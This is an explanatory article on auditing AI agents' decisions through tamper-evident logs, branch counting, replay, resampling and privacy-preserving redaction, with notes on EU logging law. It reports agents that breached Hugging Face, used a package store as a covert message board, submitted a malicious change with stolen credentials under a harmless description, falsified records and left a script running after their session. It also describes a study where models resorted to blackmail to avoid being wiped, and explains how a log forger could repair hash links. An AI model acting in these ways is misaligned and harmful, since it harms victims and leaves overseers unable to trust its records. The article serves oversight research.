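Suppose someone changes edit B's score from 0.81 to 0.41 to hide the better result. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets e07f, which doesn't match the a94b stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 7c1e, not a94b.

But a forger who controls the whole log can repair the links. They put e07f into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash to, say, 5b92, and all the links now match. The forgery is detectable only if someone else saved the original final hash, 30d5. The same is true if the forger cuts off entry 3, since the first two entries still link correctly.

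The agent shouldn't write the log or be able to change it, because it could then rebuild the hash links after an edit, leave out an entry, or record a false score that the hashes would preserve. In *AGTP-LOG*, a logging protocol proposed by Hood (2026), the platform that runs the log signs each statement with a key that the agent does not hold.

A company could still change a log it runs itself. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) makes this point and calls for an independent party to hold the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had given an outside party the final hash for each transcript when the run ended, METR could have checked that the transcripts had not changed since.

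That would not have exposed the false tool records, which were already false when they were written. To prevent such records, the program that writes the log must observe the tool directly, from a place the agent cannot reach. If it only copies what a compromised component reports, false reports can still enter the log, even if the program runs outside the agent.

### The Agent Audit Trail proposal

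The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In a draft on its website, Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format for agent logs built on linked hashes. The link is

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS puts the previous record in a standard form, so the same content always produces the same bytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, hashes those bytes, and "hex" means the result is written as 64 characters. To check a log, an auditor recalculates every link and confirms that each record refers to the one before it and that the timestamps never go backwards.

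Each record must identify the agent, the session, the action and its outcome. Sharif's August 2026 revision also requires each record to show whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. If a policy blocks a decision, the system must log the refusal before the action could have run. This would help an auditor looking for blocked branches, because a refusal written afterwards doesn't prove that anything stopped the agent in time.

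The draft lets an agent write its own records if no outside authority has verified its identity. For the higher levels of trust, it recommends a separate recorder but does not require one.

The format suits a list of actions better than a search. A record's "parent" is the record before it, not the node it branched from, and two records in a session can't share a parent. An agent that splits into parallel paths needs a separate session for each. A controller could log a beam search as one sequence of events, but the engineer would have to add fields for the tree's shape and the search scores.

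A decision record can optionally include the number of alternatives the agent considered and a hash of its reasoning. For privacy, the draft bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, so a company that wants to keep them has to store them separately. An auditor with only the log might learn that the agent considered three alternatives, but not what they were or how they scored. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a chain of thought supplied later is the original, but not to recover one that the company has deleted.

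The proposal is far from being a standard. The IETF's page lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream or responsible area director. The intended status given in its text, standards track, is the author's aim and not a decision by the IETF. The August revision expires in February 2027.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) outlined an IETF effort on auditing agents, which had the status "Proposed" in May. In September, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) set out a different design, also as an individual draft.

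### Counting what the log leaves out

If a system never logs a branch, the next entry in the hash chain links to the last one it did log. If an agent tries twelve edits and the log holds only seven, those seven entries can still form an unbroken chain, and the final hash will match even a copy held by an outside party. As with autoresearch's table of results, the auditor needs an independent count of the attempts.

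One source an auditor can check the log against is the model provider's bill. The Tree of Thoughts search on the Game of 24 took about 280 model calls per puzzle, at four calls per node. If the log for one puzzle showed only 240 of 280 billed calls, the missing 40 would be enough for about ten nodes. They might be failed requests that the program repeated or a discarded line of work. The auditor couldn't tell which from the bill alone, but would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

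A search inside a single chain of thought may use only one call, so counting tokens is better than counting calls. If the log contains 6,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider charged for 20,000, most of the text is missing. When the provider returns only a summary, the two figures will never match, but the difference still shows how much reasoning the customer can't read.

Random sampling, which METR used, answers a weaker question. If a share *m* of the activity is missing from a log, the chance that a random sample of *n* items reveals no gap is

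(1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of items are missing from the record, a sample of 100 has about a 0.6% chance of including none of them, so a gap that large will almost certainly show up. If 1% are missing, the chance rises to 37%. Sampling can therefore support the claim that a record is mostly complete, but it is poor evidence for a claim about every branch, such as that the agent reported the best of everything it tried.

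A count also covers only the accounts and machines that someone is counting. One message in METR's sample apparently came from a script that an agent had left running, more than three hours after that agent's transcript ended. Such a script can act without further model calls, so an auditor should also compare the log with records of jobs and network traffic.

Even when all the counts match, the reasoning in the log may be unfaithful, as the hint tests showed.

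### Reading millions of words

A complete record is little help if nobody recognises what is in it. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company tested the system on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

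METR's three researchers couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used an estimated $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They scanned every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the researchers and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

METR acknowledges that its analysis agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear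 that this was deceptive. When METR asked another agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Another reason for doubt is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. It believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Readers of the public report can check even less, because OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100.

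Better displays may help people find the important decisions themselves. In October 2026, Suh and colleagues described Atlas, which they built for cases like the researcher who left an agent working overnight. It draws the run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, so an auditor can tell a rejected branch from an unfinished one. It also shows the reasons for each choice and links to the resulting papers, experiments and reports.

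The study began with interviews of 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for runs lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Another 14 people then each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat workspace, with the complete transcript available in both. These 14 reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. These are the participants' own impressions, and a person can find a run easy to follow and still miss a mistake in it.

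*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an AI auditor can find the mistake in a failed run. The dataset contains 1,243 runs in which agents searched the web and gave a wrong answer. The average run had 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, three quarters of them text that tools returned. For each run, an expert marked the earliest decision that established the failure, chose one of six root causes and wrote a repair.

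SearchAuditor reads each run in three ways. The first pass looks for the error directly. The second finds requirements in the question that lack evidence and traces each back to the decision that ignored it. The third works forwards from a plan of what the question requires. Another model call then rereads the original messages around each suspected step and decides based on the evidence, so a correct pass can still prevail when the other two are wrong. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

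| What the auditor got right | SearchAuditor | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 44.9% | 39.0% |
| A step within the range the expert accepted | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| A step in that range, the cause and the repair | 32.3% | 26.6% |

Even the best method missed the faulty step in about four runs out of ten, on transcripts far shorter than METR's. The task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knew that every run had failed. The results therefore do not measure how often the auditor would find fault with a sound run. The expert labels are uncertain too, since only one person labelled each run, with suggestions from a language model.

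More than half of the errors occurred in the first two thirds of a run, so an auditor can't rely on reading only the end. The most common root cause, at 27%, was poor handling of candidate answers, which an auditor would struggle to diagnose from the final candidate alone.

With SearchAuditor's repairs, one model, Kimi-K2.6, corrected 17.4% of its failed runs on a set of web research questions, and its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. An imperfect diagnosis can help improve an agent because a wrong suggestion only leads to another attempt, but an auditor who has to assign blame needs a person to check the passage behind each finding. Liang and colleagues tested only models whose reasoning is visible, so their figures don't cover the many commercial agents whose logs hold a summary or an encrypted block.

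## What it costs to store every branch and what can be regenerated

Because OpenAI had kept its agents' full chains of thought, METR could study the options the agents never acted on. Keeping full records is usually affordable when they are text, even for a company that runs an agent a million times a day.

### The price of text and of internal states

Suppose an agent explores ten branches of 30,000 tokens each. English text takes about 4 bytes per token, so one run produces

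10 × 30,000 × 4 bytes = 1.2 megabytes

A million such runs a day produce 1.2 terabytes, so a company that keeps each run for 180 days holds about 216 terabytes at any time. Amazon's S3 storage service charges $0.023 per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes and $0.022 for the next 450, according to the 2026 rates listed by Toor of the storage company Cloudian. Storing all of it therefore costs about $4,800 a month, or about a sixtieth of a cent to keep the text of one run for 180 days.

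Amazon's cheapest archive class would reduce the bill to a little over $200 a month, before extra charges. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a retrieval fee, a minimum charge for 180 days of storage and a charge for 40 kilobytes of metadata per file. If an engineer saves each 120-kilobyte branch as its own file, the metadata costs nearly twice as much as the text, because Amazon bills part of the metadata at the standard rate. Bundling many runs into one file avoids this extra cost.

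A company that buys its own disks would have paid $1,216 for a 30-terabyte hard drive in August 2026, up from $495 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, which uses a storage vendor's figures. Two large manufacturers have already sold their output of such drives through 2027. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reports increases of up to 40% for one supplier's disk systems. Even at $1,216 each, eight drives would hold all 216 terabytes for under $10,000, not counting backups and the machines needed to run them.

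Very large searches are also affordable to store. The roughly 130 billion tokens from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort come to about 520 gigabytes, or $12 a month. (Logs from conventional solvers can be far bigger, like the 200-terabyte proof for the Pythagorean triples problem.)

Internal states are a different matter. Take a model with 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes in every layer. Its states take up

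8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 = 1.3 megabytes per token

or roughly 390 gigabytes for one run of 300,000 tokens. Storing that run would cost about $9 a month. A million runs a day would fill some 13,000 of the 30-terabyte drives every day, at a cost of about $16 million. The states of 550 runs take up as much space as the text of all 180 million runs in the half-year collection.

There is seldom a reason to save all of the model's internal states. They depend on the model's weights and the preceding tokens, so anyone who has both can feed the text back in and recompute the states for any passage, apart from small rounding differences. A model of this shape has around 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, about a third as much as the states of a single run.

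Text transcripts cost far more to read than to store. METR's analysis agents used an estimated $400,000 in credits on about 1,300 transcripts. Even if each transcript were ten million tokens long, storing them all would cost little more than a dollar a month.

### What each way of keeping less gives up

Many companies will still want to keep less, if only because reasoning logs can contain personal data. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. It doesn't mention discarded branches, so an engineer could easily class them as debugging logs and delete them within two weeks.

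The table compares four schemes for the example company. It assumes that a trigger, such as an alarm or a complaint, affects 1% of runs.

| What the company keeps for 180 days | Storage | A question the record can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 216 TB | Which options did the model weigh without writing them down? |
| Scores and hashes for all branches, text for the winner | about 22 TB | Did the controller drop a branch that was right? |
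| Full text only after a trigger | about 2 TB | What went wrong in runs that set off no alarm? |
| Full text of a random 1% of runs | about 2 TB | What happened in this particular run? |

An auditor who has scores and hashes for every branch can recompute the controller's choices but can't recover the deleted text. Mistakes such as GPT-4's rejection of crossword words it didn't recognise would therefore stay hidden.

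A trigger works only if the text still exists when the trigger goes off, so the company needs a temporary store of recent runs. Keeping two weeks of runs adds about 17 terabytes. The company also needs a rule about who can set off the trigger. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the agents after the June alert might also have let the text expire if saving it had been up to them.

Random samples are good for estimating how common a problem is. If one run in 10,000 contains a certain fault, the company has about 100 cases a day, and a 1% sample catches about one of them. After 180 days it has around 180 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. But when a customer complains about a particular run, there is a 99% chance that its text is gone. The company should sample whole runs, because scattered branches don't show how the parts of a search fitted together. The agent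 shouldn't be able to predict which runs the company will keep, in case it falsifies those, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

Replacing the full text with scores and hashes would save the example company about $4,300 a month. That saving is a weak reason to lose the evidence about branches the agent wrongly dropped, though privacy may be a stronger one.

### What a replay needs

A company might hope to delete the discarded branches and regenerate them when an auditor asks. Replay means running the same computation again to recover the same output. For an agent, this requires:

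- the exact version of the model, including the number format of its weights
- the full prompt, with any hidden instructions and tool descriptions
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is
- the random seed, from which the program generates its random numbers
- every tool result, in the order the agent received it
- the software that ran the model, its configuration and the type of chip

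The log should record the model version for every call, because the version can change partway through a run, as it did when OpenAI moved its Navier–Stokes agents to a newer model. Removing personal details from a saved prompt also prevents an exact replay, because the model would receive a different input.

Someone who has saved everything on this list may still get a different answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but does not prevent numerical differences between runs.

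These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such additions.

The order of the additions can depend on other customers' requests, because a server processes many requests together in a batch and the chip divides the work according to the batch's size and shape. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that this varying load is the main reason identical requests give different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. In one of the lab's tests, a large Qwen model answered the same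 prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different texts.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but one can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and everything the model writes after that may differ. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one such case to the 280th token, where a candidate's score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5. The chip was processing only one request, so batching isn't the only cause.

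Qi and colleagues also tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function. Changing the other requests in the batch altered two of the calls. If each call independently had that chance of changing, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 66% chance of at least one difference.

### What deterministic inference achieves

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, a small Qwen model gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they added about 61.5% overhead, which the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut to about 34%.

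The loss of speed depends heavily on the workload. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch-invariant routines cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. The paper's own system processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so the chip always divides the work the same way. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method. It works best on a busy server, because on a quiet one most of the batch is padding.

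Other methods make output reproducible only for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) gives safety audits as an example of such requests. Its method generates text the fast way, checks it with a fixed procedure and redoes any part that differs. BlockLock keeps the shape of the computation constant for a chosen request while the others in the batch change. This added 0.5% to 0.8% to the running time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. That baseline is probably slower than a commercial server, where the overhead may be different.

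Existing deterministic modes don't always make a model's scores reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact scores a model gave to possible next tokens when the server handled the same text in different ways. Most of the deterministic modes they tested matched every time for a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every test for a Gemma model. In one of the Gemma tests, the server generated a text and then read it back in, as an auditor might, and one mode gave the same scores in only 5 of 384 comparisons. Differences in scores don't always change the words, but they mean nobody can count on an exact replay.

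Qin and colleagues built an engine and formally proved that these variations don't affect its scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the batch-invariant modes of vLLM, another widely used server, but more slowly than ordinary servers.

All these guarantees assume a fixed setup. CoRun's doesn't cover changes to the chip, software version or number format, and BlockLock's also requires the same batch size. An auditor who arrives two years later would need the old software and probably the old hardware. The company must also have switched on the deterministic mode before the original run, because no one can recreate an unrecorded mix of other customers' requests.

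Replaying a run is therefore a poor substitute for storing it. Even at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, regenerating one run would cost 30 cents, nearly 2,000 times as much as storing its text for 180 days.

### Checking a stored text against the model

If the text has survived, an auditor can use the model to check it without reproducing it exactly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the logged text into a trusted copy of the model and use the original seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. Each candidate's total is

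the model's score + temperature × a random number from the seed

and the sampler picks the highest. Suppose the log contains "therefore", with a total of 8.40, but the auditor's copy favours "so", with 8.42. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but a gap of 3 would suggest a different model, a different seed or an altered log.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the setup was legitimate. The method reliably detected a model with heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. One altered word could therefore go undetected if it was nearly as likely as the original. The check adds no overhead to the original run, and processing a finished text is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

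The provider can also save a fingerprint of the internal states, which takes a few bytes per token instead of 1.3 megabytes. An auditor recomputes the states from the text and compares the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a match shows only that the model's states fit the text, not that the model wrote it. Someone could invent a discarded branch, run it through the model and save a valid fingerprint. The seed check makes this forgery much harder. But if a company generated 50 answers with different seeds and logged only the best, that answer would pass both checks, and an auditor would need a count of the attempts to discover the other 49.

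Customers of closed models can't do any of this, because they have neither the weights nor the hidden reasoning. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that providers publish a cryptographic commitment to a model and then prove that it produced a given response, including the reasoning they withhold. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The verifier learns nothing about the reasoning's contents, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The proof also doesn't establish that tool results were true. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the overhead to about 1% by auditing only a sample of requests, but it too checks whether the provider ran the promised model, not whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

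### Retired models and actions nobody can repeat

Replay and these checks all require the model. If a provider withdraws it, a customer can't run it again, however complete the log is. Anyone who uses an open-weight model can keep a copy, and a 140-gigabyte copy costs about $3 a month in standard storage. With a closed model, the customer depends on the provider to keep the weights and software that can still run them. A customer who expects audits should have the provider commit to this in the contract, and should store the text anyway.

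A replay also has to use the saved result of each tool call instead of making the call again. A live call could repeat an action such as sending an email, charging a card or deleting a file, and a web page or database may return something different the second time.

Replaying a run with saved tool results works only while the replay follows the original. If a rounding difference leads the agent to search for "pump failure" instead of "pump fault", the new query has no saved result, and the auditor has to stop or invent one. Tool results from discarded branches are worth saving even when the company deletes the surrounding reasoning, because a copy of the model can't regenerate the results.

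### Resampling from a saved point

An auditor who can't recover the original continuation can still find out which continuations were likely by resampling. This means saving the text up to some point, having the model continue from there many times, and counting the outcomes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does.

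In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to wipe the model at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their chains of thought include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally assume the motive is self-preservation.

The researchers collected 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models. For every sentence, they kept the text before it and had the model write a new sentence and finish the chain, repeating this 100 times. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. If a sentence matters, replacing it with one that has a different meaning should change the outcomes.

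A model may, however, drop an idea in one sentence and return to it three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed away, and called the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. They then used the KL divergence to measure how far the outcomes shifted:

effect = KL( outcomes when the idea never appears ‖ outcomes with the original sentence )

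Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of roughly two to four percentage points if blackmail were the only outcome of interest and happened half the time. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to threaten the executive by email, had a larger effect.

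An auditor who had only the original chain could easily have reported that the model used blackmail to save itself. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's statements about survival were mostly rationalisations. They don't rule out self-preservation, because a motive could influence the model's internal activity without depending on those sentences, and they studied only a few prompts.

They also found that replacement sentences should come from the model itself. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. An auditor who edits a log by hand and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

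### Hidden hints and missing second thoughts

Macar and colleagues then applied resampling to the hint test. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model exam questions with and without a professor's supposed opinion, 100 times each, and chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

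They moved the first sentence of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from it 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the chain, and the share usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall, so no single sentence contained the error.

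Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. That word often introduces backtracking, so the hint seems to have led the models to explore fewer alternatives. An auditor who looked only at the discarded branches would miss this, because the evidence is that there were too few of them. The auditor would have to compare many chains to see it, since a low count in one chain could just mean that the question was easy.

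### What was likely and what happened

Suppose a customer's files have vanished, and either an agent or an employee deleted them. The agent's log ends shortly before the deletion. An investigator resamples 100 continuations from the last saved point, and the agent deletes the files in 3 of them. This shows that the agent could have deleted the files and rarely does, but the real run may have been one of the rare ones. The investigator can only determine who deleted the files from a record of the deletion itself.

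Resampling is more useful if the log does show that the agent deleted them. If only 3 of 100 resamples repeat the deletion, it was a rare outcome, but if 90 do, the same situation will almost always lead to the same damage, and the company should change the agent before running it again. Even if none do, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Resampling also requires all the text that was in the model's context, including failed attempts, because these can change what the model writes next. If a continuation calls a tool, someone has to supply a simulated result, which may differ from the one in the original run.

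Macar and colleagues name computing cost as the method's main limitation. A chain of 30,000 tokens might have 1,500 sentences. With 100 continuations from each, averaging half the length of the chain, the total is

1,500 × 100 × 15,000 = 2.25 billion tokens

or 75,000 times the original. That is feasible after a serious incident but not for every run. Testing ten points spread along the chain would take 15 million tokens, or 500 times the original. In a tree search, the scores help an auditor choose those points, since a branch that lost by 0.01 is a better place to start than one that lost by 0.38.

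## Personal data in reasoning logs and the rules on keeping them

The text an auditor needs for resampling may contain facts and guesses about people that the agent left out of its answer. Some rules require companies to keep logs, while others require them to delete personal data they no longer need.

### What a discarded branch can reveal

Suppose a manager asks an agent why an employee missed three deadlines. On one branch, the agent guesses that she is ill, opens her calendar and finds a clinic appointment. On another, it guesses that she is looking for a new job and reads her emails. On a third, it finds that her software licence had expired, and it reports that as the reason. The log still contains the medical appointment, the private emails and two guesses that may both be wrong, although none of these appear in the answer.

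An agent often has to fetch data to rule out an explanation, so a thorough search can collect more about a person than a hasty one. A wrong guess about a person can also do more harm than a fact if a later reader doesn't notice that the agent rejected it, so a log that keeps the guess should record the rejection next to it.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, measured how much personal data single chains of thought contain. They invented eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and 20 people, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. In each of the 4,160 prompts (8 × 20 × 26), a model had to decide whether to share one detail. Each prompt also included an instruction to write placeholders in the reasoning instead of the real details.

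A model that correctly refuses to give a restaurant the user's age may still have written "The user's age is 41" in its reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models tested used placeholders for personal details in only about 1% of their chains or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of chains contained at least one real detail, and for six of the models the share was about half. Of the 100 leaking chains the researchers read, about three quarters simply repeated the detail in question.

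In one experiment, three models were forced to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. The share of answers that kept private details private rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning chains that used private data also rose, by about 12 points.

If each branch of a search had an independent 19% chance of containing a private detail, ten branches would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.81¹⁰) of containing at least one. Branches that start from the same prompt are not independent, so the real figure could be lower. Green and colleagues did not study searches with several branches.

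The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem to very different degrees. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models protect other people's records. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B leaked in fewer of its answers (42%, down from 55%), but 65% of its replies contained a leak in the reasoning, the answer or both. For the larger of two Gemma 4 models, that combined figure was 3%.

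### Messages between agents

When several agents share a task, their messages can carry personal data too. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive details but had sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent. The paper reports tests of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. A run counted as a leak if a sensitive detail appeared somewhere the task did not require it.

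| Where the detail appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, several agents | 46.7% |
| Messages, several agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these places, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents made the final output safer but exposed more data overall. In 41.7% of all multi-agent runs, data leaked only through the agents' messages or shared memory. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of outputs would miss, which understates the problem. Data leaked in 68.9% of the runs, so the check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9).

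The definition of a leak also covers data that never left the system. Under it, a detail may be forbidden in system logs even if the agents needed it for their work. An audit record that copies every message between agents is therefore a leak if any message contains such a detail.

*Loose Lips* (2026) examined conversations between agents, pairing seven models that sent information with five that received it. Models that completed more of the task tended to leak more. Qwen models with reasoning leaked more than their counterparts without it, but the small ones leaked heavily either way, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

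The available defences have serious gaps. The tools that El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed all filter what enters or leaves the system, so none of them inspects shared memory or messages between agents. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* found that telling a model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning made no significant difference.

Green and colleagues tried a more forceful method. They let the model finish reasoning, had a second model replace every private detail with a placeholder, and let the first model answer from the edited text. On average, the privacy of the answers improved by about 3 percentage points, but the sharing of appropriate details fell by about 8 points. The method also changes the run an auditor will later study, so the log has to show which version of the reasoning the model used.

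Limiting what the agent can open avoids this difficulty. An agent without access to the employee's calendar can't put her clinic appointment in any branch, so the appointment doesn't have to be redacted from the audit record.

### What redaction removes from an audit

A company can also redact the log after the run. This doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but it removes evidence. Suppose an agent assessing a loan writes on one branch, "The applicant is 58 and may retire before the loan ends, so refuse." It then drops the branch and refuses the loan, giving income as the reason.

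If the company replaces "58" with the label "age", an auditor can still tell that the agent considered the applicant's age, but not whether it had the right age. If the company blanks out the whole sentence, the auditor can't tell that age came up. An auditor testing for age discrimination would need the actual ages, or at least age bands, across many applications.

Redaction usually leaves search scores, visit counts and the number of attempts intact, so an auditor can still recompute the controller's choices. Names need more care, because if they are all replaced with the same blank label, the auditor can't tell whether two branches were about one person or two. If "Anna Berg" instead becomes "Person 1" throughout the run, the auditor can follow every branch that concerned her.

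Redaction also changes a file's hash, so the redacted log will no longer match a hash that an outside party saved earlier. A program can hash each passage separately so that the untouched passages still match. But anyone can work out a short detail from its hash by trying every possibility, such as every age from 0 to 120, so the program has to combine each detail with a secret random value before hashing it.

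No filter finds all the personal data in a reasoning log. Most of the models in the 2026 red-teaming study reasoned in English even when the records were in German, French or Italian, and they sometimes reproduced the records in translation. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss those passages.

A company can restrict access to the original log and give most auditors a redacted copy. This preserves the evidence, but the company still holds the personal data and needs a lawful reason to keep it.

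### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under the rules, but Karpathy's autoresearch would not.

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles in the text adopted in 2024 deal with logs.

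| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period for logs must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months. Other laws can change this, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law.

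None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU amended the Act with Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three logging articles.

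The duties will cover discarded reasoning only if it counts as an "event", a term the Act does not define. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

A broad reading has some support. Suppose a recruitment agent considers rejecting a candidate because she may be pregnant, drops that branch, and rejects her for lack of experience. A regulator could reasonably argue that the dropped branch is relevant to identifying a risk of discrimination.

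But the Act's most specific list suggests a narrower reading. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 12 requires logs to include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. It doesn't require logs to include inputs that led to no match. Lawmakers may have left these out to avoid building a store of innocent people's faces, and the same concern applies to rejected guesses about people.

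The wording probably doesn't require a company to keep all discarded reasoning. It more plausibly covers a discarded branch that did something, such as opening a personal file or triggering a safety check, because those are events in the ordinary sense of the word. A company can't be sure until a court or regulator addresses the point.

A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually help. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft and says it sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* links the European version to the AI Act and gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. The standard's abstract mentions events and risk management but not reasoning or rejected alternatives. An engineer could log each pruning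 decision as an event, but the abstract does not indicate that the standard requires this.

### Limits under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, limits the personal data a company may put in reasoning logs and how long the company may keep it. The data minimisation principle limits this data to what is necessary for its purpose. The storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general maximum number of days for keeping it.

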